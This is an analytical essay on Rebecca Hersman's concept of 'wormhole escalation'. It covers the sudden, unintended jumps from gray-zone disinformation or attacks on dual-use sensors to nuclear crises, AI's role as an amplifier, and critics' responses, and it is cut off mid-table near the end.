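# Rebecca Hersman's "wormhole escalation" and AI-enabled paths to nuclear crisis

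## The escalation ladder and the article that challenged it

Wormhole escalation is a sudden, unintended jump in a conflict between nuclear-armed states, from hostile acts short of open fighting to a crisis that threatens a state's survival or its nuclear forces. The American defense analyst Rebecca Hersman proposed the term in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in July 2020. In physics and science fiction, a wormhole is a shortcut between two distant regions of space. Hersman traced the danger to online influence campaigns, to weapons and sensors that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and to the spread of power to smaller nuclear states. She expected artificial intelligence (AI) to strengthen several of these effects. She was challenging the "escalation ladder," the strategist Herman Kahn's 1965 model of how wars grow.

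### Hersman and the origin of the article

When the article appeared on July 9, 2020, Hersman directed the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She had joined CSIS in 2015 from the Pentagon, where she had spent six years as deputy assistant secretary of defense for countering weapons of mass destruction. Her work at the Pentagon included eliminating Syria's chemical weapons and responding to the Fukushima nuclear accident.

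Hersman says the article came out of a year of thinking about "escalation wormholes" and incorporated speeches and articles on disinformation from the same period. It also draws on *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a March 2020 CSIS report that she co-wrote after a two-year study of how new sensors and information tools affect decisions in a crisis. The article is a conceptual essay that uses historical cases and other people's research to make her idea plausible, but does not test it.

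Hersman restated the argument in nearly the same words in her opening remarks at the National Defence Academy of Latvia in October 2020. In April 2022 she became director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction (DTRA, 2022). She held that post until January 2025 and is now a senior research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, *Rebecca Hersman*). She also sits on the executive committee of a project on AI in nuclear command systems at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts*, 2026).

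### Kahn's forty-four rungs

Kahn trained as a physicist and made his name at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force. In 1960 he still wrote about escalation as though nobody could control it, according to a 2023 account in Prospect magazine. The superpowers survived the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which suggested that leaders might manage a nuclear confrontation one step at a time. Kahn published *On Escalation* in 1965.

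The ladder in that book has 44 "rungs", each a more dangerous thing for a state to do than the one below. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups separated by six thresholds. Rosenblatt's 1965 review of the book, *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*, gave the same count of rungs and thresholds. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) reproduces the full list:

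| Group | Rungs | Sample rungs | Threshold at the top of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis maneuvering | 1–3 | Ostensible crisis (1) | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force (5); harassing acts of violence (8) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war (12); barely nuclear war (15) | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war, as an example to the enemy (21) | Central sanctuary |
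| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland (26) | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Unmodified attack on the enemy's forces (38) | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Spasm or insensate war (44) | None |

A threshold marks a change in the kind of conflict, one that both sides can be expected to notice. Below the "central sanctuary" line, for instance, the two powers may already be using nuclear weapons, but they spare each other's home territory. Rung 15, "barely nuclear war," is below the "no nuclear use" line because Kahn meant a weapon that goes off by accident or without authorization, or that its user claims went off by accident. The first clearly deliberate use comes at rung 21. The top rung is spasm war, in which each side fires everything it has.

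Kahn called the ladder a "scenario generator" and did not offer it as a timetable. In a passage quoted in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, he also compared it to an elevator in a seven-floor department store, where leaders choose among the options on whichever floor they have reached.

Kahn derived the idea of escalation dominance from the ladder. A state has it when, other things being equal, it enjoys "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". A side with far stronger conventional forces, for example, dominates the rungs around 12, so its opponent must either lose there or climb to a region where the odds are better. The historian Lawrence Freedman pointed out to Prospect that this leaves the decision to escalate with the weaker side, which may take the risk.

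Hersman uses "escalation dominance" more loosely than Kahn does. In a note, she describes his version as superiority at all 44 rungs, which is more than his definition requires. In her main text, she uses the term to mean the ability to achieve strategic impact while limiting strategic risk. This newer sense matters more for her argument because it describes what a state hopes to get from disinformation and cyber attacks.

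### What kept small wars small

The line between rungs 20 and 21 is the classic example of a firebreak, a clear, widely recognized boundary between kinds of conflict that slows escalation. The most important such boundary is between conventional and nuclear war. The term comes from forestry, where a firebreak is a cleared strip that a fire cannot easily cross.

Some firebreaks are shared understandings, and others lie in the equipment. For much of the nuclear age, Hersman writes, nuclear weapons and their supporting systems were separate from conventional ones. Her example is the chain of American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that began operating in 1959 to detect Soviet missiles. An enemy fighting a conventional war had little reason to attack the radars, because losing them would not have hampered American conventional operations and the attack would have looked like the start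 of a nuclear war.

Those radars fed the nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3), the people and systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. NC3 must let a president launch whenever he or she decides to and prevent anyone else from launching, and these requirements are in tension. The American version dates from the Cold War. Its designers built it for security, speed and secrecy, and took public confidence in it for granted.

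Stability at the nuclear level rested on the secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. If both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. The weapons must survive the first blow, so states harden or hide them. Hersman adds that the country must also be large enough to survive that blow. The United States and the Soviet Union met this condition, but it is much less clear whether Israel or North Korea could.

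In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described how stable deterrence at the top of the escalation ladder encourages conflict lower down, an effect strategists now call the stability–instability paradox. Two states with secure second strikes both know that all-out nuclear war would be ruinous, so each can be fairly confident that the other will not start one over a minor clash. Minor clashes then look safer, and the two states have more of them. Robert Jervis wrote in 1984 that to the extent that the balance is stable at the level of all-out nuclear war, it becomes "less stable at lower levels of violence".

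The Cold War fits this description reasonably well. Washington and Moscow never fought a full-scale war against each other, but proxy wars and covert operations went on around the world. Hersman lists some habits that helped keep these small conflicts from growing. The superpowers avoided attacking each other's central territory and worked through surrogates and third countries where they could. After the Cuban crisis, they also put more effort into crisis communications and openness about their strategic forces. Snyder's paradox is reassuring only if small conflicts stay small, which depends on something like these habits.

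### What counts as a wormhole

Hersman objects that the ladder presumes proportionality, meaning that each side answers a move with one of similar size, and that it presumes everyone shares the same idea of deterrence. Kahn is partly defensible on the second point, since he also drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed from the American one. In her remarks in Latvia, Hersman granted that many people had already dismissed the false precision of 44 rungs, but she worried that people still expected a crisis to unfold in order, with fair warning of each stage.

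Hersman replaces the ladder with the image of holes that open without warning "in the fabric of deterrence", through which rivals might "inadvertently enter and suddenly traverse between sub-conventional and strategic levels of conflict". Her definition has three parts.

**The jump is sudden.** Leaders get little or no warning that the character of the conflict is about to change.

**It is inadvertent.** No government sets out to start a strategic crisis. One side does something it considers harmless, or at least tolerable, and the other takes it as a grave threat. This excludes a planned surprise attack, however abrupt. Hersman's worry also differs from the main fear of the 1950s. Rosenblatt, drawing on Kahn's book, reports that about ninety percent of American planning attention then went to a calculated Soviet strike "out of the blue".

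**It joins the sub-conventional level to the strategic level.** The sub-conventional level, or gray zone, covers hostile acts short of open fighting between armed forces, such as disinformation, cyber attacks and the use of proxies. Kahn's ladder has some of these at rung 8, which includes illegal acts, carried out through clandestine or unattributed channels, to confuse, discredit or demoralize an opponent. But rung 8 is thirteen rungs below the first deliberate use of a nuclear weapon, with a large conventional war in between.

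The third part distinguishes a wormhole from a fast climb. A border dispute could go from mobilization to tank battles to a nuclear ultimatum to a nuclear strike in two days, but every stage would still have happened, and both governments would have seen at each one how much trouble they were in. In a wormhole, before any army has moved, a flood of forged recordings during a tense week might convince one government that its rival is trying to topple it and cut it off from its own nuclear forces. It readies those forces in response. The rival, which thought it was running a propaganda campaign, finds itself in a nuclear crisis without the conventional war that should have served as a warning.

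The definition is less precise in practice than it looks. "Strategic" is broader than "nuclear", so a wormhole may end in a crisis over a state's survival in which nobody fires a nuclear weapon. Hersman also applies the term to conventional wars that spill into the nuclear realm through systems with both conventional and nuclear uses. Those cases are sudden and inadvertent, but they don't begin in the gray zone, so they meet only two of her three conditions. A critic could fairly say that in these cases the term is a new name for an older subject, inadvertent escalation.

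### The missile crisis with social media

Hersman opens her article with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had encouraged Kahn. On October 24, 1962, the United States raised its alert to DEFCON 2, one step short of readiness for nuclear war. President John F. Kennedy had warned on television that the United States would retaliate for any nuclear attack from Cuba. The standoff between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended after 13 days.

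In Hersman's replay, the signaling goes beyond alerts and speeches. Online trolls, already in place, spread a story that Moscow has scripted, and threats in capital letters appear on Twitter. A targeted campaign turns parts of the American public against the president and weakens the credibility of the American deterrent while the president is trying to decide what to do. She observes that none of this happened in 1962, because the technology to do it in real time did not exist.

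The replay illustrates one half of her case well by showing how a gray-zone weapon could reach the people who make nuclear decisions without touching a missile or a radar. It is a weaker example of a wormhole, because the crisis is already at the nuclear brink when the trolls get involved. They add pressure and confusion near the top of the ladder, so support for a jump from the bottom has to come from elsewhere in her argument.

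### The "new nuclear paradox"

Hersman therefore proposes what she calls a new nuclear paradox, a counterpart to Snyder's idea. The harder states compete in the gray zone, the more likely a strategic crisis may become, while conventional war between nuclear powers grows less likely.

In Snyder and Jervis's paradox, stability at the nuclear level leads to conflict at lower levels, while the nuclear level stays calm. Hersman starts with competition at the lowest level and finds that the danger emerges at the top. Conventional war also becomes rarer in her paradox, whereas the older one makes limited wars more likely.

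Hersman still relies on the first half of Snyder's argument. She says Russia and China turn to the gray zone largely because open war with the United States looks too dangerous, which is the kind of displacement Snyder would expect. She disagrees with him about whether the competition then stays at that level. She argues that the Cold War habits that kept it there have weakened. Unlike most proxy wars, influence campaigns strike inside the rival's own country. The new proxies are online activists and conspiracy theorists, who are more intrusive than the old guerrillas and harder to call off. A secure second strike does little against any of this, and Hersman suspects that it "may even provide false assurance".

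On Kahn's ladder, the worst nuclear rungs lie above large conventional war, so governments that avoid fighting each other seem to stay well away from them. If Hersman's paradox holds, a long period without conventional war is a poor guide to how close two states are to a nuclear crisis. She presents this as a possibility suggested by current trends, and uses "may" and "potential" throughout. Whether it is more than that depends on whether there are plausible routes from the gray zone to the top of the ladder.

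## Hersman's argument: three ways a crisis could jump to the nuclear level

Hersman describes three ways a crisis could jump to the nuclear level. An influence campaign could reach a rival's leaders and citizens directly, an attack on shared sensors could make a conventional war look nuclear, and a small nuclear state could pull a large one into its crisis. She gives influence campaigns the most space, and they are the newest part of her argument.

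### Disinformation as a strategic weapon

Under the older view of deterrence, a state can tolerate propaganda and cyber attacks as long as its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, Hersman asks what happens if those tactics can do damage that once required a war. Her gravest example is "political decapitation", in which an enemy disables a country's leadership, possibly by combining social media and cyber attacks. A government's mere fear of this could have much the same result. Rivals have no common understanding of how serious such attacks are, so an attacker can easily misjudge how the victim will interpret them.

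Hersman cites Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea as evidence that disinformation can bring strategic gains. For months beforehand, Russian-backed outlets targeted Russian-speaking Ukrainians with manipulated photos and videos that likened their situation to Kosovo's in 1999, when NATO intervened. But Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and because Russian special forces were also on the ground in Crimea, the case can't show what the disinformation achieved by itself.

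Hersman then sets out four ways in which disinformation could push a nuclear-armed government into a strategic crisis. The simplest is the "fake-out", a forgery so convincing that leaders act before anyone exposes it. The obvious tool is a deepfake, which is audio or video that machine-learning software has altered or invented. Hersman's example comes from a NATO exercise in Lithuania. After American Stryker armored vehicles collided on a road, a forged image made it look as though the Americans had killed a local child. Lithuania's defense minister called it a deliberate attempt to turn the public against the country's allies. The image embarrassed the alliance but did not lead to hasty military action, so the fake-out remains hypothetical.

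Her most original idea is the "front-door" attack on NC3, which targets the people who rely on nuclear command systems. Officials have long worried about back-door attacks, in which hackers get into the systems themselves. In a front-door attack, millions of Americans might come to believe during a long standoff that the warning network is faulty or that the president is unfit to give orders. The equipment would still work, but the president would have to make decisions amid public distrust. He or she might act too early to look strong, or put off a necessary response, even while knowing that the claims are false.

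Secrecy protects NC3 from spies and hackers, but it makes this problem worse. The public has few authoritative facts about how nuclear decisions are made, so it can't easily check rumors. Officials also can't easily rebut lies about classified systems.

A campaign can also slow a government down by flooding it with contradictory stories. Even if nobody believes any of them, officials lose time sorting true from false. In March 2018, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned with a chemical weapon in Britain. King's College London's *Weaponising news* counted 138 separate and contradictory narratives about the poisoning in 735 articles that the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik published over the next four weeks.

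The flood did not stop Western governments from expelling more than 150 Russian diplomats, although several EU states held back. Hersman believes the outcome could easily have been different if the British information campaign had been less vigilant. But the governments had weeks to decide, and leaders in a nuclear crisis might have far less time.

Finally, a foreign state could enlist a country's citizens against their own government without the citizens knowing it. Hersman imagines online "sleeper cells", groups that an adversary builds up in peacetime and activates in a crisis to protest, defy officials and hamper the response. Unlike soldiers, these recruits might not stand down when the sponsoring state wants to end the crisis, because they have their own motives and may neither know nor care what that state wants.

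To show how fast falsehoods travel, Hersman cites a 2018 MIT study of rumors on Twitter, which found that users were 70 percent more likely to retweet a falsehood than the truth. She also describes a self-described cardiologist who wrongly claimed that a photo of two children gassed in Syria was fake. The claim got 12,569 retweets in under a week, while the correction got 43. These figures measure how far messages spread, not whether they change minds, which researchers have since tested in trials of AI persuasion.

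### The 2019 crisis and the missing F-16

Hersman's main example is the crisis between India and Pakistan in February 2019. It began when a terrorist attack at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, killed 40 Indian paramilitaries. India was about to hold parliamentary elections, and the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party had 1.2 million volunteers working on its social media campaign. A false story spread on WhatsApp that a leader of the opposition Congress party had offered a bribe to the bomber's family. Other stories portrayed the party as soft on militants. Facebook removed hundreds of fake accounts linked to Indian political parties and to Pakistan's military, but Hersman says the disinformation reached more than 2.8 million Facebook users. In her reading, material meant to win votes got out of control while two nuclear powers were approaching a wider war.

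On February 26, Indian aircraft struck what India called terrorist bases at Balakot, inside Pakistan. Pakistan sent planes over the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and in the fight that followed, shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot. India said the pilot had first shot down a Pakistani F-16.

That claim should have been easy to check. In April, two American defense officials told Foreign Policy magazine that the United States had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. A Bloomberg report in Time described India's statement as apparently untrue and noted that Pakistan had always denied losing an F-16. According to Scroll.in, India's defense minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, rejected the count, citing electronic signatures and a fragment of a missile that she said only an F-16 could use. The fragment is evidence that Pakistan flew F-16s, but not that it lost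 one. The Wire, citing the Foreign Policy article, reported that the Indian pilot may have locked on to an F-16, fired, and honestly believed that he had hit it.

The confusion let each government tell its own public that it had won. Hersman sees the benefit, since a government that has claimed victory has less need to strike again. But she describes this kind of peace as "borrowed time". Both sides go into the next crisis believing they won the last one, and each may need a bolder story than before, which she calls "disinformation racing".

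The case is a weak example of a wormhole. The crisis went from a terrorist attack to air strikes to an air battle, and both governments could see each stage as it came. Most of the false stories Hersman describes were about Indian party politics, and by her own account the dispute over the F-16 may have helped the two sides stop. The crisis is better evidence for her narrower point that nobody controls a disinformation campaign once it starts. Her warning that the next round could be worse was not tested until May 2025, when the two countries fought again.

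### When an attack on a sensor looks like the start of a nuclear war

Hersman's second route runs through entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional weapons, sensors and command systems. Most earlier work on the subject dealt with weapons and command systems. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an enemy who sees one being readied can't be sure which it is. Hersman concentrates on warning and surveillance, where the danger builds in four steps:

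1. **New missiles evade the old warning systems.** A traditional ballistic missile leaves the atmosphere and follows a predictable path. Hypersonic weapons and long-range cruise missiles fly lower and can maneuver, which makes them harder for the usual radars and satellites to detect.
2. **The defender turns to conventional sensors for help.** Drones, satellites and networks that it acquired for ordinary warfare now also help to warn of a nuclear attack.
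3. **An enemy attacks those sensors in a conventional war.** It wants to win the battle at hand, and the sensors are helping the other side to fight.
4. **The defender misreads the attack.** It has lost part of its ability to see a nuclear strike coming, and it may conclude that the enemy has blinded it in order to launch one.

Nuclear warning systems have also taken on conventional work. According to *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, American early-warning satellites only looked for nuclear missile launches until the mid-1980s. Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, also guides missile defenses and collects technical intelligence. Some Chinese experts have argued that in a conventional war China should consider acting against American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get through to targets in the region. Washington could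 easily take that as preparation for a nuclear attack on the American homeland.

Hersman credits the central idea to James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) introduced the term "misinterpreted warning" for this kind of error. His *For Better or for Worse* (2019) calls the attacks that cause it "incidental" because the attacker wants to weaken the enemy's conventional operations and damages its nuclear command system in the process. Acton adds that the United States has reduced spare capacity in its own system since the Cold War to save money, so each loss now matters more. In 2014, General William Shelton, then head of Air Force Space Command, acknowledged that losing a single early-warning satellite could leave the country unable to watch continuously for all possible launches (Carnegie Endowment, 2018).

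The danger exists even if everyone acts rationally. Unlike an attack on the old single-purpose radars, which would have had one obvious meaning, an attack on satellites with both nuclear and conventional uses has two plausible explanations. The victim has to choose between them with less information than it had before the attack. American forces could create the same problem for others. Acton expects that if the United States fields conventional hypersonic gliders, Russia and possibly China will use their early-warning satellites to track them, which would give Washington a new reason to attack those satellites.

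Entanglement is the best-supported part of Hersman's case. Nuclear and conventional forces do share systems, and some military doctrines call for attacking those systems. But no conventional war between the United States and Russia or China has tested whether such attacks would lead to nuclear escalation, and leaders who know of the danger may hold back. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, the U.S. president reportedly called off retaliatory strikes at the last minute.

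Caution also carries risks, however. CSIS ran eight tabletop exercises with nearly 150 participants for the study behind *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, and warned that leaders might refuse to use a sensor because it seemed too provocative. They would then know less about what the enemy was doing and could be taken by surprise.

### Small nuclear states and their protectors

Hersman's third route begins with the smaller of the nine nuclear-armed states. One danger is that they come to count on a great power to rescue them. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan openly became nuclear powers, Pakistan tried to seize territory around Kargil, in the part of Kashmir that India holds. President Bill Clinton called both countries' leaders and sent senior officials to Islamabad, and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, "insisted" on meeting Clinton in person. American diplomacy gave the two sides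 a way to stop fighting. Strobe Talbott, Clinton's deputy secretary of state, later wrote that the world had been closer to nuclear confrontation than in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Hersman doesn't want Washington to withhold such help, but she worries that smaller states learn to expect it, which can lead them to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The stability–instability paradox assumes that rivals restrain themselves, but here each relies on someone else to impose restraint. Hersman imagines India, in a worsening conflict with Pakistan, warning that it might cross the nuclear threshold unless the United States steps in. The United States would then "get pulled through" a wormhole rather than open one itself.

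Kargil supports only part of this argument. Pakistan's leader sought a rescue after the gamble had gone wrong. To show that the prospect of rescue encouraged the gamble, Hersman would need evidence of what Pakistan's leaders expected when they sent their forces in.

A related danger comes from allies under a great power's protection. The political scientist Barry Posen calls them "reckless drivers" because, like some well-insured drivers, they may take risks when someone else will bear the consequences. The United States is the most exposed, since it is the only country with a formal nuclear umbrella over many allies. Hersman points to Japan and South Korea, which face North Korea, and to NATO members near Russia that may want to test the alliance's resolve. She acknowledges the view that this risk was low in the Cold War, when losing one small partner would not have upset the balance of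 power. But she argues that power is now more dispersed and that American interests are more likely to diverge from those of allies.

The third danger comes from small arsenals. Without a secure second-strike capability, a country such as North Korea may get only one move in a crisis, so it is under intense pressure to strike early. Better surveillance adds to that pressure. Hersman and colleagues argue that if North Korea suspected American drones could find its mobile missiles, it might treat any surveillance aircraft overhead as a threat to its arsenal, whatever the aircraft's mission.

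Openness can be dangerous for small nuclear states, although it helped to steady relations between Washington and Moscow. Israel, for example, relies on ambiguity about its weapons. Hersman suggests that gray-zone tactics could expose a country's nuclear capabilities or procedures. If hackers published the locations of a small state's hidden missiles, its leaders might feel they had hours to use the missiles or lose them, even though no army had moved. Hersman gives such exposure only a few lines, but it fits her definition of a wormhole better than most of her longer examples because it leads directly from the gray zone to the nuclear level.

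### Where AI comes in

AI plays a secondary role in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*. Hersman describes four uses for it, three of them in influence campaigns. It can produce deepfakes. It can also identify people who are likely to respond to a message and tailor the message to them. The possible targets she lists include military communities, people who live near sensitive facilities, and arms control negotiators and inspectors. Finally, AI helps to automate propaganda, so that campaigns can spread more of it and react faster to events.

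She goes too far on this last point when she suggests that automated propaganda may make it easier to get past encryption and alter articles on trustworthy news sites. Software that writes and spreads posts does not break encryption, so someone would still have to hack the publisher.

AI's fourth job is to help armed forces find targets and interpret sensor data, which makes conventional weapons more precise and gives commanders a wider view. It also makes the sensors more valuable, and so more tempting to attack.

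More data can also leave leaders worse informed. Hersman and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated command tasks in which extra relevant information did not improve participants' performance and reduced their trust in their teammates. They expect some officials to dismiss an AI system's conclusions because nobody can explain them, and others to trust the system too readily. Either mistake could be serious in a crisis. However, the same tools might also reassure a government by confirming that its rival is not preparing an attack.

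In all three routes, AI amplifies what people do. People start the influence campaigns, order the attacks on sensors and decide how to respond. Hersman describes no AI system that decides whether to use nuclear weapons, so a rule that kept humans in charge of every launch would not block any of the three routes.

### Her remedies, and what became of New START

Hersman does not think entanglement can be fixed mainly by separating nuclear systems from conventional ones again. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, which she wrote with colleagues, gives several reasons. Many sensors with different uses now share a single platform, and nuclear and conventional forces depend on each other's information. Nuclear warning needs conventional sensors, because the older warning sensors can miss the newest missiles. Hersman and her colleagues also could not imagine the United States fighting any conventional war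 without these systems.

Hersman and Acton both want to bring nuclear and conventional planners together. The same equipment serves both missions, but the planners still work in separate communities, with different ideas about what is dangerous. Hersman therefore calls for realistic exercises in which senior leaders practice making decisions with confusing information before a real crisis. Acton thinks the easiest first step is for each military to teach its own officials that an attack on a warning system may have a conventional motive.

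Hersman also wants societies to become more resilient to manipulation before a crisis starts. She would extend the "see something, say something" habit from suspicious packages to suspicious information. She wants talks on strategic stability to cover information risks and calls a discussion of norms for information and cyber warfare "long overdue".

She doubts such measures would be enough without limits that rivals agree on. Since their arsenals differ, she favors flexible arms control, in which each side might give up something different. Such deals would be hard to verify. By her own account, states like gray-zone tactics because they can deny using them, so a ban would be difficult to enforce. Hersman hopes publicly available information, such as independent analysts' findings, could help verify compliance where inspections are unacceptable. She concedes that this works only if people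 can trust the information, and she expects adversaries to use forgeries to discredit it.

She was also pessimistic about existing arms control, writing in July 2020 that the expiration of New START in February 2021 seemed "nearly unavoidable". New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and it capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. The two countries extended it for five years in February 2021, as NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026) notes. It expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

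The wider talks Hersman asked for have barely begun. In November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. On November 19, their presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three already have such a dialogue with Britain and France, and that it has produced no tangible results on arms control since 2010.

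## Those who keep the ladder and those who doubt the shortcuts

Other writers have applied and cited Hersman's article, and at least one pair has criticized it directly. Syed Ali Zia Jaffery applies her model to India and Pakistan in an essay on a CSIS website. James Johnson, a specialist on AI and nuclear risk, cites her twice in his notes without disputing her. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, name her among the writers whose reasoning they reject, but they criticize arguments about entanglement and do not discuss influence campaigns.

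Some people who work on AI governance share Hersman's concern about forgeries and misread signals. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI hosted with a research lab at Berkeley. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or inviting observers to military exercises, make rivals less likely to misread each other. Participants worried that a government in a crisis might not know whether a recording was genuine, or whether a person or a machine had ordered an attack. Forgers had already tried something like Hersman's "fake-out" in March 2022, when a deepfake of Ukraine's president told his soldiers to surrender. Participants proposed watermarks for AI-generated content, shared reports of AI incidents, and hotlines. But hotlines only help if the other side answers, and China's military refused a call from the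 American defense secretary when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023.

### A ladder with movable rungs

Johnson (2021), like Hersman, denies that a crisis must climb the ladder in order, but he still uses the ladder to lay out the options open to two nuclear-armed rivals. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, he writes that states can skip rungs and can go down as well as up. In his account, AI adds new rungs and shortcuts, and makes it easier for each side to misjudge which rung the other is on.

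Johnson cites no passage from Kahn about skipping rungs, but Kahn's comparison of the ladder to a department store elevator fits the idea well. Kahn also drew up a shorter ladder of 16 steps, which suggests he did not think 44 was the true number. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) quotes a 1984 RAND report as observing that Kahn "did not require that his ladders be uniquely correct". Hersman's complaint about treating escalation as rigid and orderly therefore applies better to some of Kahn's readers than to Kahn.

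Three students, Lo, Ng and Lo, defend the ladder more fully in *Reconstructing the Ladder*, a 2022 prize essay for the online journal The Strategy Bridge. They argue that a single line of steps still describes a rivalry best, because governments can't easily keep their disputes separate. In 2021, for example, the United States tried to cooperate with China on climate while competing elsewhere, but Beijing refused to separate the two.

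Those who keep the ladder think its steps change. States add and remove steps through their weapons, public statements and habits, and geography matters too. After a slow mobilization in 2001 left India unable to punish Pakistan for a terrorist attack, India developed a doctrine of quick, limited strikes. Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile in 2011, which many analysts saw as an attempt to put a nuclear step low enough on the ladder to deter such strikes. States can also add steps that slow a conflict down. India and China have had agreements since 1996 that limit the use of firearms on their Himalayan border, and their soldiers have mostly fought there unarmed or with improvised weapons, including stones.

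Lo and colleagues note that Kahn's ladder has no rung for disinformation, although rung 8 comes close. They also concede that they did not examine how states agree on the order of the rungs, which is a larger gap. They doubt, for instance, that anyone can easily say whether an attack on vital satellites is worse than a skirmish on land. Hersman's objection is strongest here, because two governments could each add a rung for disinformation and put it at very different heights.

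### Haste or caution

Jaffery accepts much of Hersman's account of the gray zone. He argues that India could do Pakistan more harm by inflaming its sectarian divisions online than by a "surgical strike", and that such a campaign is easier to carry out and harder to deter. He says most of the social media accounts inciting sectarian violence in Pakistan in 2020 operated from India.

He is more confident than Hersman about firebreaks. He thinks the lines between kinds of war still hold for India and Pakistan, because both lag in the technologies that would blur them. From Kargil in 1999 to the 2019 crisis, the fear that one side would cross those lines restrained both governments and prompted other countries to step in. Even if the lines blur, he expects a leader to hesitate to attack a surveillance system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, because nobody could predict the response.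 But he warns that a crisis would be more dangerous if one side could not tell what level of escalation it had reached.

Jaffery gives more weight than Hersman to one danger involving small nuclear states and their protectors. India might escalate because it expects American support, and Washington might then hold back for fear of a nuclear war. He cites the political scientist Vipin Narang's finding that Pakistan once deliberately used the risk of escalation to draw in mediators, above all the United States. This finding gives Hersman's argument about expected rescues some support that the Kargil case alone could not provide, although Jaffery says that Pakistan has since given up the strategy.

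Kroenig and Massa go further and argue that even a government under attack would have no good reason to rush. They complain that theorists of entanglement write about "pressures" and "spirals" without explaining why a leader would decide to launch. They believe the unstated reason is usually "use it or lose it," the idea that a state that fears for its nuclear weapons will fire them before an enemy can destroy them.

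They object mainly that launching first would be a terrible choice against an enemy with a secure second strike. Suppose a leader sees a 10 percent chance of a disarming nuclear strike and knows that launching first would almost certainly bring nuclear retaliation. Launching would make a nuclear attack on the leader's country far more likely. The leader could instead negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional forces, send submarines to sea or move mobile missiles into hiding. A small nuclear strike meant to frighten the enemy into stopping is no better, because it works mainly by threatening more strikes, and a state with a vulnerable arsenal can't make that threat convincingly.

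Kroenig and Massa also make the practical objection that a government would have little time to respond to an approaching bomber. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour covers 100 kilometers in six minutes. A government that detected it at that distance would have to identify it, inform its leaders, decide, transmit the order and launch before the bomber released its weapons. Kroenig and Massa also find that states used such dual-capable systems, or threatened to, in the Cold War, in the 1991 Gulf War and in the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and no leader chose nuclear escalation. They conclude that the United States can keep building these systems and targeting those of its rivals.

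This is a good case against a calculated nuclear launch, but a weaker one against Hersman's argument. The bomber example concerns ambiguous weapons, whereas she concentrates on sensors. None of the three historical cases was a major conventional war between two nuclear powers. Kroenig and Massa's options for a frightened government also include putting nuclear bombers on alert and making veiled nuclear threats. A wormhole requires only a strategic crisis, and a government doing those things is already in one.

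### How the network is built

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at the Hoover Institution, thinks general claims about haste and caution overlook the equipment involved. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the danger from a cyber attack depends on the structure of the network it hits. She does not discuss Hersman, but her argument is relevant to both the gray zone and entanglement.

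Schneider describes three paths to nuclear use:

- **Deliberate:** a state chooses to use nuclear weapons as part of its strategy, perhaps to disarm an enemy or to avoid losing a conventional war.
- **Inadvertent:** a state attacks something for ordinary military reasons, and the enemy escalates because it thinks its nuclear forces are in danger.
- **Accidental:** no government chooses nuclear use, but a crew misunderstands an order or a safety mechanism fails.

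Deliberate use is more likely when a state is sure that its cyber attack will cripple the enemy, because that is when it is most tempted to strike first. Uncertainty makes inadvertent and accidental use more likely.

To explain how certain an attacker can be, she uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks break up as they lose nodes (the stations) or links. A network's critical threshold is roughly the share of nodes it can lose before it falls apart.

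A made-up example with seven stations shows how much the design of a network matters. In the first design, six stations connect only to a central hub, using six links. If an attacker destroys the hub, none of the other stations can reach each other. In the second design, the seven stations form a circle, and each connects to the two nearest stations on either side. If an attacker destroys any three stations, the other four can still reach each other, but destroying four well-chosen stations can split the rest. This design needs 14 links, more than twice as many, and has more places where secret information could leak.

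Schneider combines this with the question of entanglement:

| | Large hubs, few pathways | Small nodes, many pathways |
|---|---|---|
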